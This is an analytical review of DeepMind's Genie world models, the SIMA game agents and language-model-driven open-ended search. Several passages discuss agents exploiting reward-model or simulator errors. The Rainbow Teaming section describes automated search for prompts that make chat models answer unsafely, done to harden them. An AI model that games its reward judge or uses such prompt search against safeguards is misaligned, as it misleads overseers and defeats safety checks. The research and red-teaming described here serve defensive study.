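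At first, only a small group of testers could use Genie 4. On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that eligible AI Ultra subscribers could use it in Project Genie. AI Pro subscribers could join a waiting list, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). The wider release lets more people explore worlds by hand, but training an agent would require software access, which Google had promised only to early-access partners of its developer services.

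### How long a world stays the same

Published figures for Genie 3's consistency range from one minute to several because they measure different things. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, but its visual memory goes back only about one minute. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* makes the same distinction. Suppose a player leaves a courtyard with a blue fountain and returns 90 seconds later. The streets in between may have looked coherent, but the frames that showed the fountain are now older than the model's visual memory, so the fountain could be red or missing.

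A session limit can reflect cost or caution as well as what the model can do. Project Genie limited generations to 60 seconds, although DeepMind had claimed five months earlier that the same model could stay consistent for longer.

The figures for Genie 4 are also inconsistent. The Indian Express reported that it could keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) described two minutes as the maximum length of an experience, up from one. The doubling fits the 60-second cap or the one-minute memory, but not the several minutes of consistency claimed for Genie 3. In mid-November, DeepMind's page described a few minutes of continuous interaction. A few days later, Mynavi News reported that the page gave about one minute.

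| Model | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | 16 frames | How far back the model can look |
| Genie 2 | Up to 1 minute | How long a world can stay consistent (most published examples last 10–20 seconds) |
| Genie 3 | About 1 minute | How far back the model can look |
| Genie 3 | Several minutes | How long a world stays largely consistent |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie | 60 seconds, then up to 3 minutes from November 2026 | Longest session |
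| Genie 4 | Up to 2 minutes | How long a scene stays consistent, as reported at launch |
| Genie 4 | About 1 minute | Continuous use, as reported in November 2026 |

Subscribers can therefore now explore a Genie 3 world for longer than a Genie 4 world. The Genie 2 and Genie 3 announcements also claim consistency without describing a test of it. A useful test would measure how often an object is still there, unchanged, when the player returns after a given time.

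### What DeepMind has not published

DeepMind has published less about Genie's design with each new version. The 2024 paper on the first Genie gave the number of layers, the training settings and the computing power, although DeepMind did not release the trained model or the training videos. The Genie 2 announcement outlined the architecture but gave no parameter count and did not identify the training videos. It also did not explain how the model learned which key causes which movement, so it is unclear whether Genie 2 still relied on latent actions.

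Google DeepMind launched Genie 3 without a paper, as The Algorithmic Bridge noted. The announcement says that each frame depends on the earlier frames and the user's actions. It does not give the model's size or training data, or explain how the model takes a minute of history into account many times a second, which was probably the hardest part to engineer.

DeepMind's page for Genie 4 describes the model's capabilities and limitations but doesn't give its size, training data, frame rate or running cost. Gemini's role is also unclear. gen-ai.news calls Gemini 3.8 Flash the engine underneath Genie 4, whereas Mynavi News describes it as a guide that watches the scene and plans what should happen next. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the improvements came from more data, larger models or new methods, which makes it hard to predict how far they will continue.

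### What a training environment needs

A reinforcement-learning agent needs an environment with good pictures, a reward, a way to start again, rules that stay the same, episodes long enough for the task, suitable actions, and steps that take little enough compute to repeat billions of times. The Genie models have improved most on picture quality, episode length and speed.

| Need | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
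|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | None | None | None | None built in, but Gemini can judge whether a step succeeded |
| Reset | Same starting image | Same starting image | Same text prompt | Same prompt or image |
| Stable rules | 16-frame memory | Some unexplained events | One-minute memory | Drifts with time and edits |
| Episode length | Seconds | Up to 1 minute | Several minutes | 1 or 2 minutes |
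| Actions | 8 latent actions | Keyboard and mouse | Mostly navigation | Navigation and typed instructions |
| Speed | About 1 frame a second | Real time only at lower quality | 24 frames a second | Real time |

Genie's most serious gap is that it provides no reward. XLand's simulator tracked every object, so its software could check exactly whether an agent was holding a purple sphere. Genie generates images without a record of the objects in them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and simulates only the results of the agent's actions. A person or another model must therefore judge success from the frames.

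Errors in that judgement matter most on difficult tasks, which are the ones a curriculum should choose. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and a judge approves 18 of the successes and 49 (5%) of the 980 failures. About 73% of the rewards then go to failures, although the judge is right about 95% of the time. Training on those rewards could teach the agent whatever made the failures look successful.

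Genie 4 has an early form of such a judge. According to Mynavi News, Gemini 3.8 Flash can break a goal into steps, check the generated video to decide whether each step has succeeded, and revise the plan. But Gemini also directs the scene, and if it can change the world to help a step succeed, its approval is weak evidence that the agent did anything right. A training system would need to separate judging from directing.

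An agent can make any number of attempts from the same starting image. Genie 2's developers showed several players taking different actions from one starting frame, which lets an agent compare the consequences. However, the image determines only what it shows. In the first Genie, each new frame involves random sampling, so a room behind a closed door may hold a key on one attempt and nothing on the next. An agent like AdA, which adapts by remembering earlier attempts, needs the hidden parts to stay the same. Saving all the generated frames and resuming from them might keep places the agent has already visited the same, but only within the model's memory.

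Stable rules are harder still. According to DeepMind's page, details and objects in Genie 4 can drift, especially in longer sessions and after several complex edits. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that small inaccuracies tend to accumulate when a model generates each frame from the previous ones. A simple calculation shows how quickly this limits an episode. If every frame has the same small chance $\varepsilon$ of a serious fault, a run of $n$ frames is free of faults with probability

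$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

DeepMind gives no fault rate. As an example, if half of all one-minute runs at 24 frames a second had no fault, there would be one fault in about 2,100 frames. At that rate, only a quarter of two-minute runs and about one in a thousand ten-minute runs would be free of faults. The real decline would probably be steeper if errors accumulate.

A simulated world's rules can also be stable but wrong. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that an agent trained on inaccurate physics could become very good at problems that exist only in the simulation. An agent may also learn to exploit the errors. Inaccurate physics matters little for an agent that will only play games, but a robot that has learned the wrong weight for a cup may drop it. A narrow simulator is easier to check against recordings from the real world. The Free Press Journal,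 citing Wikipedia, reported that Waymo, a self-driving car company, had used Genie 3 since February 2026 to build a specialised model for driving simulation.

Even a faultless two-minute world would be too short for many useful tasks, such as cooking a meal or repairing a machine. One could divide these tasks into short stages, but an agent trained on separate stages gets little practice at planning across them. The Free Press Journal also considered two minutes short for a long training run, but a run can consist of many short episodes, so the more serious limit is on what an agent can do within each episode.

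Later models do not always offer richer actions. Genie 2 accepted keyboard and mouse input, and its published examples included bursting balloons and opening doors. Genie 3's developers say that agents can directly perform only a limited range of actions, and that events prompted by text are not necessarily the agent's own actions. Prompting rain, for example, can test how an agent copes with it but does not teach the agent to handle objects.

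In a DeepMind robot experiment, Gemini 4 Argon, then Google's newest leading model, broke a task into steps and passed them to Genie 4 as text captions. In one demonstration, Genie 4 simulated a humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo, playing draughts. Such a simulation can show how a plan might turn out, but it does not test whether the robot's motors could carry out the plan, because Genie 4 received descriptions of the steps and not motor commands.

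Cost is the hardest need to assess from outside. If each of AdA's 100 billion training steps took one frame of Genie 3, the training would need about 132 years of generated video. Finishing in five weeks, as AdA did, would take about 1,400 copies running continuously. Google may be able to afford this, but the Genie 3 announcement does not specify how much hardware one copy needs. An agent that starts from a model already trained on human data should also need far fewer steps than AdA, which had no such training. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) questioned whether such expensive models would have valuable immediate uses.

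Genie is better suited to the more modest task of testing agents than to training them. Faults in a test world may lead researchers to misjudge an agent, but the agent does not learn from them. A single copy of Genie 3 can generate a thousand one-minute worlds in less than 17 hours, and a person could check the doubtful results. DeepMind's researchers have already placed SIMA, their agent for 3D games, in worlds from Genie 2 and Genie 3 and given it instructions such as to open a red door.

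### Is the supply of worlds endless?

Bruce and colleagues wrote of an "endless variety" of worlds. The Genie 2 announcement described a "limitless" curriculum, the Genie 3 announcement an "unlimited" one, and DeepMind's Genie 4 page an "infinite playground" for robotics. These models could generate a practically unlimited number of different videos. But XLand's supply of games was practically unlimited too, and Hughes and colleagues still judged that AdA was running short of novelty.

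The 2024 definition, which several of Genie's own developers helped to write, does not count a model trained on fixed data as open-ended, whether the data is text or video. The first Genie can turn a child's drawing and a photograph of a canyon into worlds that look completely different, but in both the player runs left, runs right and jumps. An observer interested in the pictures would keep finding new ones, but one interested in how the worlds work might soon have little left to learn. The later models cover far more kinds of places and events, so a human observer would take much longer to reach that point.

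Any further variety has to come from outside the trained model. Prompts are one source, since a person can describe a machine invented after the training videos were made. But the model can only fill in the machine's behaviour from the description and older footage. If a fixed language model writes the prompts, the combined system has a wider range but still depends on past data. It would still need an outside check on its results, which is Hughes and colleagues' condition for such systems.

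The learner's own progress could provide that check. An algorithm could describe a world, measure how much the agent still has to learn there, and then keep or alter the description, much as ACCEL edits the blocks in a maze. But estimating regret requires scores, and Genie provides none. The missing reward therefore affects the choice of worlds as well as learning within them, and a judge that wrongly approved failures would also lead the algorithm to choose the wrong worlds.

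Retraining can also give Genie new material. DeepMind has released a new version every 8 to 14 months, and each could learn from footage that its predecessor lacked. Recordings of agents exploring Genie's worlds may reveal useful strategies, but they contain no new evidence about the physical world. If Genie wrongly predicts that a glass survives a fall, recordings made in its worlds will repeat the mistake, and only footage of real glasses can correct it.

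## SIMA agents and self-improvement in generated worlds

DeepMind has trained an agent called SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) inside Genie's worlds. SIMA plays 3D video games by following instructions in everyday language. Its second version, SIMA 2, learned from its own attempts in a commercial game and in worlds generated by Genie 3. One Gemini model set the tasks and another scored the attempts. The scores served as the agent's reward, which Genie does not provide.

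The SIMA papers share no authors with the position paper on superintelligence, and the SIMA 2 paper does not cite it, but the ideas overlap. Clune worked on both versions of SIMA, and the SIMA 2 paper presents its results as a step towards the open-ended algorithms that he, Stanley and Lehman had called for.

### The first SIMA

DeepMind announced the first SIMA in March 2024. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) described the long-term goal as an agent that can do anything a person can do in any simulated 3D environment. SIMA saw only the images on the screen, acted only through a keyboard and mouse, and had to choose its moves while the game kept running. These restrictions made learning harder, but they let SIMA start playing a new game without any special connection to it and learn directly from recordings of people playing.

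Every running copy of a commercial game needs a graphics processor, so the team could not run the hundreds or thousands of copies that reinforcement learning often uses. Instead, the team relied on behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict a person's next action from what that person saw. It collected recordings in seven commercial games, including the Viking survival game Valheim and the space-exploration game No Man's Sky, and in four research environments.

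Some people played freely, and the team added written instructions to the recordings afterwards. Others played in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The paired recordings are better evidence of what an instruction means because the instruction came before the action, whereas one written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do. Most of the training was on tasks that take less than about ten seconds, such as collecting carbon or going to a spaceship.

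A scene often suggests what to do in it. An agent that sees a knife, a carrot and a chopping board may start chopping whatever the instruction is. To make the instruction count for more, the team had the network score the possible actions twice, with the instruction and without it, and then exaggerated the difference:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) + \lambda\,\big[\pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\big].$$

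$\pi$ stands for the network's raw scores for the actions, and $\lambda$ sets how much to exaggerate the instruction's effect on them. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the knife. Without the instruction, the network scores chopping at 3 and picking up the knife at 1. With it, the scores are 2 and 1.8, so chopping still scores higher. If $\lambda = 1$, chopping falls to $2 + (2 - 3) = 1$ and picking up the knife rises to $1.8 + (1.8 - 1) = 2.6$, so the agent picks up the knife. In the three research environments where the team tested this correction, SIMA did noticeably worse without it.

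To find out whether skills carried over to unfamiliar games, the team trained each agent on all but one environment and tested it in the one left out. It also trained a specialist on each environment alone. In the unfamiliar environments, the agents almost always did better than an agent that received no instructions, and sometimes matched the specialist. They could walk down a hill or pick up an object by its colour in a game they had never played, partly because most games use the left mouse button to grab things. The specialists were better at actions specific to their own game.

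Goat Simulator 3 is the clearest case, because the image-processing parts of the network had not been trained on it either, though they had been trained on some of the other held-out environments. The agent trained without the game performed about as well as the Goat Simulator specialist. But the team had little data from that game, so the specialist was probably a weak baseline, and each agent in these comparisons came from a single training run. The main SIMA agent, which trained on most of the environments together, outperformed the specialists by 67% on average, so practice in one game did help in others.

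SIMA succeeded in 34% of attempts on a set of No Man's Sky tasks, compared with 60% for experienced human players and 11% for an agent that received no instructions. The human score was low partly because the judges were strict and failed players who did something unnecessary first, such as opening a spaceship menu before recharging a mining tool.

### SIMA 2 and its Gemini base

The first SIMA learned language from scratch, so it understood little beyond the vocabulary of its training recordings, and it could not reply. Google DeepMind announced its successor, SIMA 2, which can discuss its goals with the user, on 13 November 2025. The technical report, *SIMA 2: A Generalist Embodied Agent for Virtual Worlds* (Bolton, Lerchner et al., 2025), followed in December.

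SIMA 2 is a Gemini Flash-Lite model with further training. Flash-Lite is less capable than Gemini Pro but fast enough to play in real time. Without the further training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks across the ten training environments, and Pro completed 7.0%, although the team had put considerable effort into their prompts. Evidently, what the models had learned about games from text and images was not enough to teach them which keys to press.

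The team first trained Flash-Lite on a mixture of gameplay and the ordinary training data for Gemini models. Most of the gameplay came from people, as before. Those recordings contain no reasoning or conversation, so the team used Gemini Pro to add both to a small number of high-quality examples, consistent with what the player saw and did. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Each task had a saved starting point, an instruction and a test of success, such as whether certain text appeared on the screen. Contractors invented most of these tasks by exploring from random points in the games, and the team discarded those that a person could not finish in time.

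Training on gameplay alone tends to destroy a language model's other abilities, so the team mixed in ordinary data. This preserved much, but not all, of Gemini's reasoning. The scores below are changes from the original model.

| Test | After training on recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
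| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Bolton and colleagues call these losses minor, which understates a drop of one fifth in the science score. The result still matters because an agent that lost most of its general knowledge while learning to play games would be a poor route to general intelligence.

Gemini Pro can direct SIMA 2 when a user wants more careful reasoning. Pro periodically reviews recent video, gives the next instruction and writes a summary to use in its next review. In one demonstration, the two models followed a diagram for building a campfire.

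### Familiar and unfamiliar games

The team trained SIMA 2 in three research environments and seven commercial games: Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Space Engineers, Valheim and Wobbly Life. It tested the agent on unfamiliar games with ASKA, a Viking survival game like Valheim, and 50 tasks from MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. It also tried SIMA 2 informally in The Gunk, a story-driven adventure game, and in worlds generated by Genie 3.

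In the familiar games, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for humans. The 31% is not comparable with SIMA 1's 34% in No Man's Sky, because the new tests covered more games and were harder. For example, some tasks required the agent to stop acting once it had finished.

The gap between SIMA 2 and people is probably wider than these figures indicate. The people had the same time limits as the agent, sometimes as short as three seconds. They often ran out of time because of slow connections or a moment's inattention, and did better without the limits. SIMA 2 remained weakest at gathering resources and at combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for instance, requires approaching from downwind and often chasing it.

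In the unfamiliar games, SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten points. SIMA 1 completed two of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, and SIMA 2 completed 26. SIMA 2's success rate across attempts was not necessarily 52%, because the team tried each kind of task from 15 starting points. Minecraft is unfamiliar only in a narrow sense, because Gemini must already have known its objects and rules from the many texts about it. ASKA is a better test because its early release came out only in June 2024.

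For comparison, Bolton and colleagues recruited people with general gaming experience who had never played either game. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2's initial performance was approaching that of a human newcomer, but warned against overinterpreting the comparison. People mostly failed because they ran out of time, while the agent mostly failed because it explored poorly.

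The more important difference is in learning after the first attempt. The newcomers learned the controls and the layout within two or three tasks, so the team counted only their first. SIMA 2's memory covers only a short stretch of recent play, and its network changes only when somebody retrains it. AdA, the XLand agent, improved from one attempt to the next without retraining, but only on the kinds of task its simulator could produce. SIMA 2 can handle far more varied worlds, but it needs separate training to improve in a new one.

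### The self-improvement loop

That process uses two more Gemini models in addition to the agent. It has five steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of a running game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 tries to carry it out, using only the screen, keyboard and mouse.
3. A second Gemini model, the reward model, scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100. It considers whether SIMA 2 completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
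4. The attempt and its score go into a store of experience.
5. The next version of SIMA 2 trains on this store, and the cycle repeats with the new version.

The task setter can also receive the latest results and concentrate on weak skills, which makes it an automatic curriculum. It relies on Gemini's general knowledge of what a player in this situation could do next, whereas the methods tested in mazes calculate regret. Bolton and colleagues did not compare it with a random choice of tasks, as the AdA team had done with its own curricula, so its contribution is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

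The Decoder compares the method with Voyager, an Nvidia agent that uses a language model to set itself goals in Minecraft. Voyager controls the game through a programming interface and improves by saving code that worked, whereas SIMA 2 plays from the screen and improves through changes to its network. The Decoder also loosely describes SIMA 2 as evaluating its own performance, but a separate model does the judging.

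The team wrote the reward model's instructions by trial and error, comparing its scores with human preferences between pairs of attempts. These comparisons can show whether the better attempt gets the higher score, but not whether 50 is the right threshold for success. If every score rose by ten points, the model would match human preferences equally often, but more attempts would count as successes. Although the team also collected direct human judgments of success, it describes fitting the instructions only to the pairwise preferences.

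Setting achievable tasks makes the scoring more reliable. For example, if a judge approves 90% of successes and 5% of failures, most of its approvals go to failures when an agent succeeds in only 2% of attempts. When the agent succeeds in 20%, the judge approves 180 successes and 40 failures per 1,000 attempts, so only 18% of its approvals are wrong. A task setter that moves gradually from what the agent can do to what it nearly can do therefore also limits how much the agent learns from the judge's mistakes. For the same reason, it is risky to attempt anything the agent almost never achieves, such as a discovery that depends on a long series of steps.

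Google DeepMind says the cycle lets the agent improve "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This is accurate only for the practice itself. Human play provided most of the data for the initial agent, people wrote the prompts for both Gemini models, and a fixed list of human-written tasks replaced the task setter in one experiment.

### Training in ASKA

Bolton and colleagues used the loop in ASKA and in worlds from Genie 3. They do not report how many attempts SIMA 2 made or how many rounds of training it went through, so readers cannot compare the gains with the effort they required.

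| Experiment | Initial SIMA 2 | After self-improvement | How the team judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed list of tasks | Succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks | Succeeded on all of them | Gemini reward model |
| ASKA, tasks from the task setter | Stopped earlier in the game's progression | Built a shelter within an hour | Progress in the game, with a person giving instructions |
| Genie 3, urban worlds used in training | Lower scores | Higher scores on nearly every task, often by 25 points or more | Gemini reward model |
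| Genie 3, natural worlds used only for testing | Lower scores on most tasks | Higher scores on most tasks | Gemini reward model |

ASKA suits the experiment because SIMA 2 had not trained on it and its crafting menu differs from those in the training games. The team first left out the task setter and used a fixed list of human-written tasks, such as gathering berries, sleeping in a shelter and opening the menu of a workshop hut. This let them test whether practice alone improved the agent.

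SIMA 2 learned to recognise a previously unfamiliar rain collector and to put out a campfire. Its average score eventually exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more. This does not make it a better player, because the score penalises unnecessary actions and SIMA 2, unlike the people, had practised exactly these tasks with the same reward model. An agent that learned what the reward model scores highly would also improve on this measure, even if it played no better.

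The other ASKA experiment avoids this problem. The team switched on the task setter and prompted it to focus on skills that help a player to progress, such as gathering, crafting, using menus and building. When the results showed that the agent was bad at crafting, the task setter gave it more practice, and the agent eventually learned to craft. Each version of SIMA then played a new game from the start, with a person telling it what to do next. The self-improved agent got much further than SIMA 1 and the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within the hour.

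This is the best evidence for the loop, because the game determines whether a shelter exists. But the result is modest. Building a shelter is an early step in ASKA, where players go on to found a village and assign work to its inhabitants. A person chose the order of the steps, and people had told the task setter which kinds of skill to develop. The agent had learned to carry out more instructions, but not to decide what to do in ASKA.

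Bolton and colleagues report no scores for the ASKA-trained agent in its original games or on the programming, mathematics and science tests. Those scores would matter because, if the agent loses some of its skill in old games each time it learns a new one, training in many worlds one after another would not produce general ability.

### Testing and training in Genie worlds

Researchers have used Genie's worlds with SIMA in two ways. One is to test an agent that has trained elsewhere. Bolton and colleagues generated photorealistic natural and urban scenes with Genie 3 and told SIMA 2 to go to particular places in them. It could find its way there, although all of its gameplay training was in video games and research environments. Encouragingly, the tests show that an agent can carry basic navigation over from game graphics to realistic images, but the team gives no success rate, so it is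 unclear how reliably the agent does this.

The other way is to train the agent in the generated worlds. The team ran the loop on urban Genie 3 worlds and kept natural ones for testing. Typical tasks were to find a lollipop in a sweet shop and, in the natural worlds, to walk to a red mushroom. Bolton and colleagues do not give the number of worlds. They call the experiment the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, meaning one that can in principle generate any kind of environment. Clune had proposed such a model in 2019 to supply an open-ended learner with environments to learn in.

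The improvement in the natural worlds is the more important result, because SIMA 2 had not practised there and could not have improved just by memorising city streets. But the urban and natural tasks require much the same skill, recognising a named object and walking up to it. The team kept mainly to navigation, the kind of action Genie 3 handles best, so the experiment gives no evidence that an agent can learn to use tools, follow a long plan or handle objects in a generated world.

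Genie also provides less to correct the agent than ASKA does. ASKA's program has fixed rules that determine whether a campfire is burning, regardless of the reward model's output. In the Genie experiment, learned models supplied both the world and the reward. If Genie drew a vague red shape and the reward model accepted it as a mushroom, the agent would earn a high score for reaching it, and nothing in the loop would reveal the error. A simple check would have been to place the Genie-trained agent in ordinary games and measure its success there with on-screen text, but the team does not report doing this.

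### How far the loop could go

Bolton and colleagues write that the agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly", but their experiments do not test this. Scores on the fixed ASKA tasks rose steadily over successive rounds, but a score with a maximum of 100 must eventually stop rising. Steady progress over a few rounds is also consistent with a limit well below the maximum. For example, suppose the loop can take an agent no higher than 90 and each round closes a third of the remaining distance. An agent starting at 30 would score 50, 63, 72 and 78 over the first four rounds.

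A better test would leave the list of tasks open, count the new skills that appear in each round, and check whether they keep appearing after the easy ones run out. AdA's apparent plateau suggests they might not. SIMA 2 has far more possible tasks than AdA had, because Gemini can describe anything that people have written about. But the choice of tasks still depends on Gemini's predictions of what a player might want to do, and the agent can learn only what the available worlds allow.

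The loop is also not recursive, because it does not improve its own means of improvement. Only the agent trains, while the task setter and the reward model stay fixed, so learning to play better does not make the agent better at choosing tasks or recognising success. Once its play becomes too subtle for the reward model to tell good attempts from better ones, the loop will stop providing useful feedback. Google can replace both Gemini models with newer ones, which might move this limit, but those improvements would come from its ordinary training of Gemini, not from SIMA 2's experience.

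Bolton and colleagues describe robotics as an eventual application of SIMA 2 and its navigation in photorealistic worlds as a proof of concept. Nobody on the team claims that it can already do real-world tasks. A robot has to control its joints and cope with weight, friction and damage, which an agent does not learn to do by using a keyboard. Abi Raad and colleagues had noted that games are convenient because one can restart if the agent crashes a spaceship.

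Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, was interested but cautious. According to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he said that earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded, and called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". He kept an open mind about robotics, but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". It is harder because mistakes can be permanent. It may be easier partly because its physics stays the same everywhere, whereas every new game has its own rules and controls.

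### DeepMind's games research in 2026

DeepMind released SIMA 2 only as a limited research preview for a small group of academics and game developers, so few outsiders have been able to check the self-improvement results. In August 2026 the company was still presenting it as its general game-playing agent. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, name no successor and say that SIMA 2 "achieves human-like play" in complex games. This claim goes further than the technical report, in which combat remains a clear weakness.

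Their post describes a research partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, a space game that has run continuously since 2003. Thousands of players trade, form alliances and fight in its single shared universe, and a plan there can take months to carry out. DeepMind hopes to use the game to study abilities such as learning new skills without forgetting old ones, remembering for longer than a model's context allows, and planning over weeks or years. The loop in ASKA and Genie did not test the first two, and the technical report lists very long tasks and a short memory among SIMA 2's main limitations.

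Moufarek and Bolton say the research will begin in an offline copy of EVE Online and then move to EVE Frontier, a related game whose players can program parts of the world and so change the rules. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only when the agents' capabilities are mature. EVE Frontier addresses one of the limits of the SIMA 2 experiments, since human players would keep adding things that neither Gemini nor the game's designers had thought of. It would also make progress harder to measure, because the agent's opponents and allies would be learning too.

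## Open-ended search with language models: prompts, programs and research tasks

SIMA 2 improves by changing its network, and it needs a game to practise in. A simpler loop works on anything made of text, such as an instruction, a program or a plan for an experiment, because a language model can rewrite text directly. The loop has four steps:

1. Keep an archive of candidates.
2. Pick one or more of them and have a language model write a variation.
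3. Score the variation by running it, comparing its results with known answers, or asking another model to judge it.
4. Keep the variation if it is better than what the archive already holds, or different in a useful way, and start again.

Open-ended search with language models uses an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model generates the variations. Hughes and colleagues point out that the model can also select among them. DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs this way, and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves an agent's own code. What each system can find depends largely on which variations it keeps.

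### Promptbreeder: evolving the instructions

The wording of a prompt, the text placed before a question, can greatly affect how well a language model answers. Automatic Prompt Engineer, an earlier system that wrote prompts automatically, stopped improving after about three rounds. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) aimed to sustain improvement by keeping the prompts diverse. All five authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one, Rocktäschel, later co-wrote the position paper.

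Each member of Promptbreeder's population has two task prompts, which the model applies one after the other, and a mutation prompt, which tells the model how to change them. With $P$ for a task prompt, $M$ for a mutation prompt and $+$ for joining two texts together, the new task prompt is

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P).$$

For example, $P$ might ask the model to solve a maths problem, and $M$ might ask it to explain the instruction as if to a child. Promptbreeder also changes the mutation prompts, using a fixed instruction $H$ that asks the model to summarise and improve them:

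$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M).$$

Fernando and colleagues used a population of 50 and typically ran the system for 20 to 30 generations. In each generation, the members compete in random pairs. The system tests their prompts on 100 randomly chosen questions with known answers, and a mutated copy of the winner replaces the loser. A batch of 100 is a noisy test: if one prompt would answer 84% of all questions correctly and another 80%, and each was tested on its own batch, the worse prompt would win almost a quarter of the time. Such mistakes slow the search, but they also let some weaker prompts survive, which may help diversity.

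The system picks at random from nine ways to make a variation. One ignores the population and writes a fresh hint from the problem description. Another shows the model a list of current prompts, with near-duplicates removed, and asks it to continue the list. A third works backwards from a correct solution to an instruction that could have produced it. In one variant, the researchers listed the prompts from worst to best but told the model they ran from best to worst, because otherwise its new prompts were too similar to the last one listed.

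Promptbreeder beat Plan-and-Solve, a leading hand-written prompting method, on all eight reasoning tests when both used Google's PaLM 2-L model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Best Plan-and-Solve version | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.5 | 83.9 |
| Algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 40.2 | 62.2 |
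| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 50.1 | 71.8 |
| Arithmetic (MultiArith) | 97.7 | 99.7 |

The margin over other automatic methods was smaller. OPRO, a prompt optimiser from the same period, had reached 80.2% on the school maths problems. Promptbreeder's best prompt for those problems was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Someone choosing prompts by how sensible they sounded would probably have discarded it. On a hate speech recognition test, Promptbreeder evolved two long prompts that scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-sentence instruction, which is an easy baseline to beat.

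Unlike SIMA 2's loop, Promptbreeder also improves its means of making changes. Removing any of its self-referential parts hurt performance in nearly all cases. Rewriting the problem description at the start helped most, more than the later mutation of mutation prompts. The recursion stops after one level. The instruction $H$, the selection procedure and the model's weights never change, and Fernando and colleagues list the fixed structure of the prompting as a limitation. Prompts are scored on questions with known answers, so a run on one test cannot raise its score further once its prompts answer everything correctly.

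### Keeping the best of each kind

Selecting by score alone tends to lose stepping stones. Suppose two programs for planning deliveries score 70 and 40. The first cannot be improved, but a rewrite of the second would score 90. A search that keeps only the highest scorers will delete the second program before trying the rewrite.

Quality-diversity search protects such candidates by comparing each only with others of its kind. Its best-known version, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into a grid by features the designer chooses and keeps the best one found for each cell. If the grid sorts delivery programs by method, both programs survive, because each is the best of its kind.

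*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this to safety testing by searching for prompts that make a chat model answer unsafely, so that developers could retrain the model to resist them. The paper lists its authors under Meta, UCL and Oxford, but they include Parker-Holder, Rocktäschel and Roberta Raileanu, who now leads DeepMind's open-endedness team.

Their grid crosses ten risk categories with ten prompt styles, giving 100 cells that each hold one prompt. In each round, the algorithm picks a stored prompt at random and a different target cell, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell, and the algorithm discards the result if it is too similar to the original. The model under test then responds to the new prompt. A judge model compares this response with the one the cell's current prompt produced,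 and the algorithm keeps the more effective prompt.

The judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method because language models' judgements match people's more often when the models compare two things than when they grade one, and because a fixed scale stops being useful once a candidate reaches the top of it. The judge also votes several times with the order of the responses swapped, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

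The researchers tested whether the archive mattered by running two restricted versions of the method. One wrote every prompt from scratch, ignoring the archive, and the other only rewrote prompts within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method. This is more direct evidence for stepping stones than most of the field has, because the second version removed only the movement between cells. The researchers checked the results partly with GPT-4, which had no role in the search. It agreed with human raters on 81% of a sample of 100 cases, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (83%).

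Samvelyan and colleagues then retrained models on the archive. They report that this made them significantly more resistant, both to attacks the models had not seen and to another round of the same search, without reducing their general ability or helpfulness.

The grid also limits the search, which can fill and improve 100 cells but cannot add an eleventh category of risk. Samvelyan and colleagues call the method open-ended and cite the 2024 definition, but an observer interested in new kinds of weakness would find nothing new once the grid was full, much as POET runs out of obstacle courses.

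### A language model as judge of interestingness

One way to avoid a fixed grid is to ask a language model what is worth keeping. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) uses this approach to choose an agent's training tasks. It argues that every formula for novelty or curiosity so far has produced pathologies, because a search that maximises the formula finds things that score well without being interesting. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and therefore leaves the judgement to a language model.

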